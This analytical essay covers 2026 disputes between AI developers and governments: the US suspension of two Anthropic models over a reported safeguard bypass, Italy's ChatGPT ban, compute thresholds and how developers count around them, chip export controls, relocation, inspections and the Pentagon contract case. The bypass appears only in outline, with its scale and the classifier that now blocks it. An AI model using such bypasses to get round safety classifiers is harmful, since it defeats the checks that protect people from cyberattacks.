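The two sides give different accounts of 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it didn't explain.

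At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the restriction applied "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

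The letter did not bar American users. But it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic said it was complying but disagreed. It argued that a narrow flaw didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

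Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, recorded that his access ended at 9:59 p.m. Less than five hours passed between the letter and the shutdown, and most customers learned of it only partway through. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for Fable 5 in their sales platforms and coding tools, because some could have been updated to the newest model automatically. Companies could switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed available, but might have to repeat their own checks first.

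Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan. Two days later the dispute reached Congress, where a letter raised questions about what the new use of export law would mean for other AI companies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

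The government gave way in two stages. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, but kept the controls on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the letter. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

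Fable 5 came back with an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks over 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. It also blocks more coding requests that are harmless, which then go to an older model. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had got worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

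Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to notify officials of significant bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a bypass is. Ratings on the scale depend on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it.

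### Was the order justified?

Lutnick's letter gave a reason for the order but no evidence. According to Dawn, he wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a White House adviser. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after he refused. He argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

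Anthropic had helped make that argument plausible by repeatedly saying that models like Mythos were too dangerous for the general public and by presenting Fable 5 as safe because of its safeguards. When a major investor reported a way around those safeguards, officials couldn't know on the first day how widely the technique worked. They were already suspicious of the company. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a few weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that organisation without needing a threat.

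Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. It mainly argued that the technique gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion to it. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extremely strong.

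On this evidence, the bypass was probably minor, and an 18-day shutdown was too much. But most of it comes through Anthropic, which ran the comparison, gave Moussouris the report and relayed the Center's opinion. The company's claim that the government had approved Fable 5 is also weaker than it sounds, since one source close to the company said only that officials had not objected. A pause of a few days while both sides examined the report would have been easier to defend. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access itself.

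The way the government imposed the order made defiance more likely. Lutnick's first letter set no end date, and officials complained to reporters that Anthropic had betrayed their trust. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that the Commerce Department publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and how likely other models were to pose the same threat. Publishing this would also have answered the suspicion that the government was singling out Anthropic, which had already quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

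The legal basis was doubtful too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told industry that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Anthropic negotiated.

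### Why the dispute ended in 18 days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in competition with OpenAI, and investors would be wary of a company whose best product the government could switch off. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also mentions a heavy reliance on federal contracts. This seems to be wrong, because government contracts make up less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, according to its share prospectus as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Commercial customers and investors were therefore a much stronger reason to settle.

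No public figure exists for what the suspension cost. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that lifting the controls raised its pessimistic valuation of Anthropic from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its median valuation stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are model outputs, but they are consistent with the idea that the order mattered mainly because of the risk of something worse.

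The government also had reasons to end the restriction, which had deprived foreign allies and American companies of a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. The administration presented itself as a promoter of American AI, and its executive order of 2 June had said explicitly that it did not create mandatory licensing for models. Officials said from the start that they wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic fixed the flaw.

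A quick settlement still required a problem that Anthropic could fix. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials at first insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass. Many experts think that is impossible for any current model. If they are right, holding to that demand would have kept Fable 5 off the market indefinitely. Blocking one known technique took about two weeks, and the settlement became possible when the government accepted that fix together with promises about future releases.

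Neither side had to admit a mistake. Anthropic still maintains that the bypass was minor. In a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said he was withdrawing the controls after an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, which implies that the risks had changed. Anthropic had obeyed the order within hours, so the government had no disobedience to punish. Its public criticism annoyed officials, but they didn't respond with a harsher measure. After the order, the two sides argued and bargained without escalating further.

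The detailed terms of the bargain are secret. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments from Lutnick's letter of 30 June: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but it set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the new classifier mattered compared with the commitments, or what would count as a breach. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that similar actions could follow.

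The order changed the behaviour of at least one other developer. At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. One person told Axios that the administration had in effect created a licensing system. OpenAI's response is some evidence in favour of firmness, because a rival became more cautious without any order against it. But companies now know that a report can take a model off the market, which may make them slower to report flaws in a partner's model or more eager to report flaws in a competitor's.

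### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy had suspended an AI product three years earlier. On 30 March 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It objected that OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and didn't check users' ages. ChatGPT had also leaked some users' conversation titles and payment details ten days before. As with Fable 5, the order did not explicitly require a shutdown, but OpenAI could not run the service without the data, so it blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

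The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Some Italians got around the block, and the use of tools that hide a user's location rose. A suspension in one country can therefore hurt customers immediately but soon lose some of its effect, especially if the product remains on sale in neighbouring countries.

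The Garante published its conditions within two weeks. OpenAI had until the end of April to explain how it used data, let people object to their data being used for training, offer ways to correct or delete false information, and ask users to confirm their age. Stricter age checks could follow later. OpenAI made most of the changes, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. The suspension lasted longer than Anthropic's, but anybody could compare the conditions with what OpenAI had done, and companies with similar products could see what the authority expected of them.

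The return did not end the investigation. In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches of data protection law and ordered it to run a public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. The Court of Rome put the fine on hold in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The suspension of the product had changed it within a month, while the fine took another 20 months and was then annulled. The annulment doesn't prove that the suspension was wrong, since a judge reviewing a fine doesn't decide whether the earlier emergency order was necessary. But that order had its effect long before any judge looked at the case, as in the example at the start of this section.

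### When developers withhold products

Developers can also withhold a product from a market whose rules they dislike. This is a partial exit, and a company may choose it because it needs time to comply, wants to turn customers against the rules, or both.

In June 2024, Apple said it would withhold Apple Intelligence and two other features from customers in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to let rivals' products work with theirs, and said that compliance could endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that the features would harm competition. If Apple meant to put pressure on the Commission, the announcement at first made the regulator more suspicious.

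Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU on 31 March 2025. The Commission had made no visible concession by then, and earlier that month it had ordered Apple to open several iPhone functions to competitors' devices. Apple asked for the law's repeal that September, and the Commission refused. Some of the delay might have happened anyway, because Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish in the same update that brought the features to Europe. This makes it hard to tell how much Apple gave up because of the dispute.

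Meta's case is less clear. In July 2024, it said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. At the Irish data protection authority's request, it had just paused plans to train its AI on Europeans' public posts. In December, the EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on when companies may use personal data to develop AI models. Meta launched a limited version of its assistant in Europe in March 2025 and resumed the training plans soon afterwards.

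Meta had wanted clearer rules and got some, but the Irish authority had requested the opinion, and many other companies needed the same answer. No public evidence shows that the missing models influenced the opinion.

Withholding a service has won a concession from a government at least once. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia over a law that would make it pay publishers, and restored it about a week later after the government agreed to amend the law. Meta tried the same in Canada in 2023, but the Canadian law stayed in force and Meta kept the block. Apple and Meta probably put less pressure on the regulator in Europe, and lost less themselves, because they withheld features that Europeans had never had, whereas the news blocks removed something people already used.

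## Limits on computing power and the threat to leave

A regulator can affect what a developer builds next by limiting computing power, whereas suspending a product affects something the developer has already built. Governments limit computing power by placing extra duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a certain amount of compute, and by controlling who may have the chips.

Chips appeal to regulators because they are countable, expensive and made by few companies. Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, a chip can only be in one place at a time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, describes leading clusters of over 100,000 AI chips that cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that for years, using more compute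 in training reliably produced better models, so a regulator could estimate roughly what a planned model would be able to do and concentrate on the few companies that could afford to train one.

### Thresholds and how developers adjust to them

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), roughly a month's work for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also used 10²⁶. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), no research has found that models become especially dangerous at 10²⁶. Lawmakers chose the number to catch the next generation of models.

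A developer close to a threshold can often get below it by changing what it counts. In the invented example below, one unit is 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's threshold is 1.

| Activity | Compute used | Narrow count | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Failed stretches that engineers had to repeat | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| Versions the developer tried and dropped | 0.3 | – | 0.3 |
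| A larger "teacher" model whose answers the new model learned from | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Generating artificial training data | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **1.9** | **0.8** | **1.9** |

The narrow count of 0.8 accurately reports what the final run used. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended a similar count that leaves out repeated computation and discarded versions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that this would let developers omit much of their work. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that V3 had learned from. The example illustrates how much a count can leave out, although DeepSeek had no threshold to avoid.

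Developers can also make a model better without much more training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem step by step before it answers and does better the longer it works. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. These models rely more on computing power used while answering, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Many small models working together raise the same problem. In early 2025, Caputo suggested that gains from larger training runs might be ending, but he acknowledged that researchers disagreed. Even if those gains continue, the case against relying on training compute alone holds, because other methods now contribute a lot.

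OpenAI presumably built o1 because it worked, not to escape a bill that was about to fail. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company is adjusting to a threshold, since a company that is dodging the rule and one that is following the research may do exactly the same thing. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that regulators who know companies have an incentive to dodge will start auditing how they train their models. Such audits would burden the companies and use up scarce inspectors without necessarily making anyone safer, and they could lead to a serious dispute between the two sides over how to count computing power.

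The EU has partly protected itself against developers counting computing power in ways that keep a model under the threshold, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below that threshold. Developers there gain less from such counting than they would under a fixed limit, but they are also less certain which rules apply to them.

### Counting rules, or regulating the company

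One response is to agree on how to count computing power. Casper and colleagues want developers to count all the computing power they use on a project, including for teacher models and abandoned versions, but not what went into resources that others have published for free. A regulator might still count a resource that the developer itself published recently, perhaps within the past six months. Otherwise a company could release a half-finished model, download it again and restart its count from zero.

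They also propose separate thresholds for money and compute. Training data written by people costs a lot and uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses plenty, so a developer could stay under a single threshold by switching between them. Developers could estimate what they can't measure, but would have to justify the estimates in an itemised report that an auditor can check. Regulators would update the rules often.

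Work that only reduces risks to society would not count toward the limit, so that a developer isn't punished for testing its model. This rule is sensible but the most likely to cause arguments, because much safety training also makes a model more useful, and a company near the limit has a strong incentive to describe its work as safety. Casper and colleagues would require a rigorous justification for each exemption. The regulator would then again have to judge the developer's motives, which a numerical threshold was supposed to avoid.

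Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation less on individual models and more on the companies that develop them. In their sample law, the rules apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company has to manage the risks of everything it does, including how it guards secret algorithms and screens its staff, which don't depend on the size of a particular model. It could report regularly on dangerous new abilities in any of its systems, so nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. American law already treats many banks and insurers this way because their products change too fast for a regulator to approve each one.

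They reject dangerous abilities as the trigger for regulation, even though these are what regulators worry about. If finding such an ability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to test for it.

A company that spends $5 billion could try to escape the spending test by dividing the work among five subsidiaries, none of which exceeds the $1 billion limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common control tests in banking law. With only five to ten firms at the frontier in the United States, such a split would also be obvious. I find this convincing for the largest developers, which spend so much that no plausible accounting would bring them below the limit, but less so for a company that builds a very capable model for a fraction of the usual cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept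 that their approach could miss dangerous models behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to that.

Lawmakers can combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. California's 2025 law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and applies its heavier duties only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a mixed trigger a reasonable intermediate step, although it still has some of the problems of counting compute.

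### American chip controls and the responses to them

Over several rounds, the US has imposed controls on chip exports to China and Nvidia has responded. Nvidia supplies chips, so the case is only indirect evidence of how AI developers would behave.

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with a slower connection to other chips. A year later, the government dropped the test of connection speed and set limits on total performance and on performance relative to a chip's size. The H800 failed the new test. Nvidia then offered the H20, which computes much more slowly but has fast memory, so it still runs already trained models well.

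*OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate the governance of compute, accurately describes both chips as attempts to work around the controls, but Nvidia sold them openly and they met the limits in force when it designed them. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled AI in China, she would restrict that chip the very next day. In her view Nvidia was defeating the purpose of the rule, though Nvidia could reply that the purpose of a published limit is to have companies stay within it, as it had done.

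The Trump administration tightened the controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which halted sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. That December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far stronger chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions imposed in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips, buyers had to screen their own customers, and chips passing through the United States were subject to a 25 percent tariff.

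Beijing then restricted imports of the H200 because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that deliveries were negligible even though more buyers had licences. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) summarises licensing records released by a House committee, in which every entry is marked "Approved, not shipped". Some chips did get through later, since Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of this generation to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October.

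The records also embarrassed the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which grants the licences. Eastland and Ford point out in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that BIS let Tencent buy 150,000 chips although the Pentagon had put the company on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. According to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

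In mid-November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in data centres outside China, which they had been able to do instead of buying them. BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale interprets this unusual wording as a sign of a split within the government (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). It adds that the rule departs from the Commerce Department's earlier advice on remote use, which had also weakened the legal case for the Fable 5 order.

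The new rule requires a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China, or in another listed country, more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for American companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

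On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China but gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of these exports, had lost the chief executive post the week before, and that the board was setting up a committee on national security and export controls. Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in may have mattered as much. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures against the new rule but did not specify them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

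Nvidia responded to restrictions by redesigning its products and lobbying, never with a coercive measure of its own, so its response was adjustment and contestation more than escalation. The relationship between the U.S. and Chinese governments is closer to escalation, because each can hurt the other and China has now threatened to. The controls have clearly had an effect. Chan told a House committee that Chinese developers have less computing power than their American rivals, partly because of the controls, and have had to get more out of each chip. But methods that save compute also help developers stay below a training threshold, so the controls can gradually weaken rules that rely on such thresholds.

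### Can an American developer leave?

A developer that dislikes its government's rules might threaten to move abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the leading American companies could not carry out this threat because the president could stop them under existing law. A reader can accept some of the argument's premises and reject others.

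A company that moved its headquarters abroad but kept renting American data centres would still be within the US government's reach. To become independent, it would have to take with it its chips, money, staff and intellectual property, above all its model weights.

A company that moves its own chips abroad is exporting them, even if it doesn't sell them, so the government can block the move through export controls. To stop a company from moving its money and model weights, the president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets him freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest. He has to declare an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, but past presidents have read those words broadly. The government can use both powers without a new vote in Congress, and violators can go to prison.

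A leading developer couldn't leave secretly. It would have to move millions of chips, and smugglers move them in batches of a few thousand. Hundreds or thousands of employees would know about the plan, and any bank, cloud provider or shipping company that helped would also be breaking the law.

An AI developer also couldn't simply abandon its assets and start again abroad. Redwood Research accepts that the government probably couldn't stop individual employees from leaving with their private savings, so existing law has less control over staff than over any other part of the company. But their knowledge alone is probably not enough for them to compete with the companies they left. They would also need new chips, and the US government can threaten chipmakers' access to American equipment and software if they supply the new company. Most large international banks do business in the United States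 and would refuse to take the company as a customer.

The last premise is that the government would use these powers. Redwood Research compares a leading developer leaving to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects officials of both parties to want to prevent such a move. Some Americans benefit from Nvidia's exports, but hardly anyone in the United States would gain from a developer's departure.

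I think the argument is strong for chips and weaker for model weights. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have restricted exports of closed model weights, but nobody enforced it and the November rule formally repealed it. The emergency powers act also exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok, and a developer could argue that it covers weights. The government might lose that case but could still win in practice, because a developer in the middle of a move can't wait a year for a judgment. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a doubtful legal basis and took effect within hours.

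Redwood Research expects even a gradual move to provoke a backlash. I am less sure, since a company could open one foreign data centre a year, each for an ordinary commercial reason, and no single opening would look like a departure. Officials might not react until much of the company was already abroad. They would still have leverage over its chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the November rule can apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if their use changes. A friendly host country might protect the company's managers from arrest, but it would struggle to replace Nvidia as the company's chip supplier.

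The argument covers only American companies. A developer in Europe may find it easier to move, particularly to the United States, which would probably welcome it, but it would still depend on American chips wherever it went. None of these powers stops a company from moving between American states, such as from California to Texas, though it may not gain much by moving if California's rules still apply to it.

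A developer can withdraw a product from one market without moving anything, so a threat to withdraw remains credible even when a threat to relocate isn't. An American developer may therefore be able to threaten the EU in a way that it can't threaten the US government. The strength of the threat depends on how much the developer earns in Europe. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but a few days later he said it had no plans to leave.

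Redwood Research concludes that companies can't use relocation as a bargaining chip. It doesn't discuss what they would do instead, so what follows is inference. A company that can't leave can still sue, lobby, look for gaps in the rules or conceal things. The honest developer in the earlier exit calculation, which would rather leave than face repeated wrongful findings, now has to stay, so it has more reason to fight each one. But a company that expects to deal with the same regulator for decades also has more to lose from a bad reputation. Being unable to leave could make it more cooperative if it thinks the regulator is fair, and more hostile if it doesn't. A government that relies on its power to keep companies from leaving should care more about wrongful findings, because it will no longer see anyone leave in protest.

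### Registered chips and inspectors in the building

Some writers want much stricter control over compute than any country has today. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a system modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of the most capable AI. Belfield would start with a unique number for every chip and a central registry, then add random audits and a record of each change of owner, and only later build controls into the chips themselves. A country without certification would lose access to imported advanced chips, so companies there would have a reason to want a competent regulator, but they would also suffer for their government's failures.

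*AI 2040*, a detailed scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends an agreement between the United States and China called Plan A. Under it, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections, and nobody could resell a chip without permission. Each country would regulate its own companies and send auditors to the other's data centres. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

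Critics called this a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by a blogger who contributed some of Plan A's text, compares the regulation with the rules for addictive medicines, under which manufacturers and pharmacies register and accept inspections. He estimates that it would make the chip industry one of the most annoyingly regulated in America, up from about average, and raise prices by a few percent. He concedes that enforcement can provoke evasion with dangerous side effects, as drug prohibition did with the cartels. But he expects chip factories to be even easier to regulate than the makers of addictive medicines, because they are fewer and belong to bigger companies. This seems right for factories, but it is less reassuring about the chips they have already sold, for which a smuggling trade exists.

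Secret projects are the main worry for any such agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the forecasters expect to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through sales records and the size of data centres. They assume that China hides the other 1.5 percent and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can, and calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that about 99 percent of relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

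If the world had 20 million advanced chips, 1.5 percent of them would still be 300,000, more than most developers own. The forecasters' confidence therefore depends on the hidden project falling steadily behind as the open ones grow, and on somebody eventually noticing it. They put its chance of success below 10 percent and conclude that a government wouldn't find it worth trying. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China might sign the agreement and cheat even if the secret project was likely to fail. The forecasters' estimate doesn't address this motive, because it covers only the project's chance of success.

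Other advocates of an international slowdown would put human inspectors inside the developers' offices, which they call whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work beside the staff, question them, and read the company's messages, code, work logs and records of computer use. The advocates argue that this needs no new technology, since developers already log most of what their employees do. They answer the objection that inspectors would learn trade secrets by saying that foreign spies can steal those secrets anyway, which is unlikely to reassure a company's lawyers. Safety inspectors would most want to read employees' doubts about a model, but employees may stop writing these down if they know that a foreign official reads their messages.

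If a country refuses to admit inspectors, the advocates suggest that other countries could slow its AI projects through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. They present this threat as deterrence, and it may be one reason a government would agree to inspections. But a country might refuse because it has a secret project or because it doesn't want foreigners in its military laboratories, and the inspectors would have no way to know which.

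## Lawsuits, lobbying and appeals to other governments

A developer that can't leave a country can still ask a court to overrule the regulator, help elect politicians who will change the law, or ask its home government to pressure a foreign one. Governments also enlist others, for example by telling a company's customers to stop buying from it.

An outsider can end a dispute that the two sides couldn't. A developer that loses in court can give in without conceding that the regulator was right, and a new law can remove the duty they were fighting about. But outsiders also raise the stakes. If the developer in the earlier hypothetical case sues to stop an audit, the regulator has to defend its power to audit anyone, so it may keep fighting when it would otherwise have narrowed its request. A government that takes up a company's cause may have its own aims and continue the dispute after the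 company would rather settle.

### A contract dispute with the Pentagon

The longest court fight between an AI developer and the US government began over a purchase. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude with fewer limits than Anthropic allowed. The case shows a good deal about how a government can punish a company for refusing it and how far courts will limit the punishment, but little about inspections, because the department wasn't inspecting Claude for safety.

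*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

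In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered more than once to help the department switch to another supplier.

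Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

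The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance’* (Huamani, 2026). In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

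Until then, Anthropic had turned down a contract term and criticised the department, but it had not disobeyed an order. Trump saw the company as the aggressor and accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military. This is the pattern Pruitt describes, in which each side thinks it is only defending itself.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in San Francisco and on the same day asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the designation under the second law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports the company's claim that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in the near term.

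Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists outside briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. In the D.C. Circuit, one outside party filed a brief supporting the government.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban on 26 March while the case continued, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, though Bloomberg Government gives the date as 27 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, but thought it would be worse for a court to manage how the military obtains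 AI while the United States was at war with Iran. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law allowed. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after it had already taken two of the three measures. The department had also abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic had a backdoor into Claude once the military had installed it. After the designation, which treated Anthropic as a saboteur, the department had continued negotiating with the company and told it that the two sides were very close to a deal.

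On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the two laws differ.

| | Designation that Lin struck down | Designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, data extraction or other manipulation |
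| Whether the law requires a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Why the court thought the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because of the dispute over contract terms |
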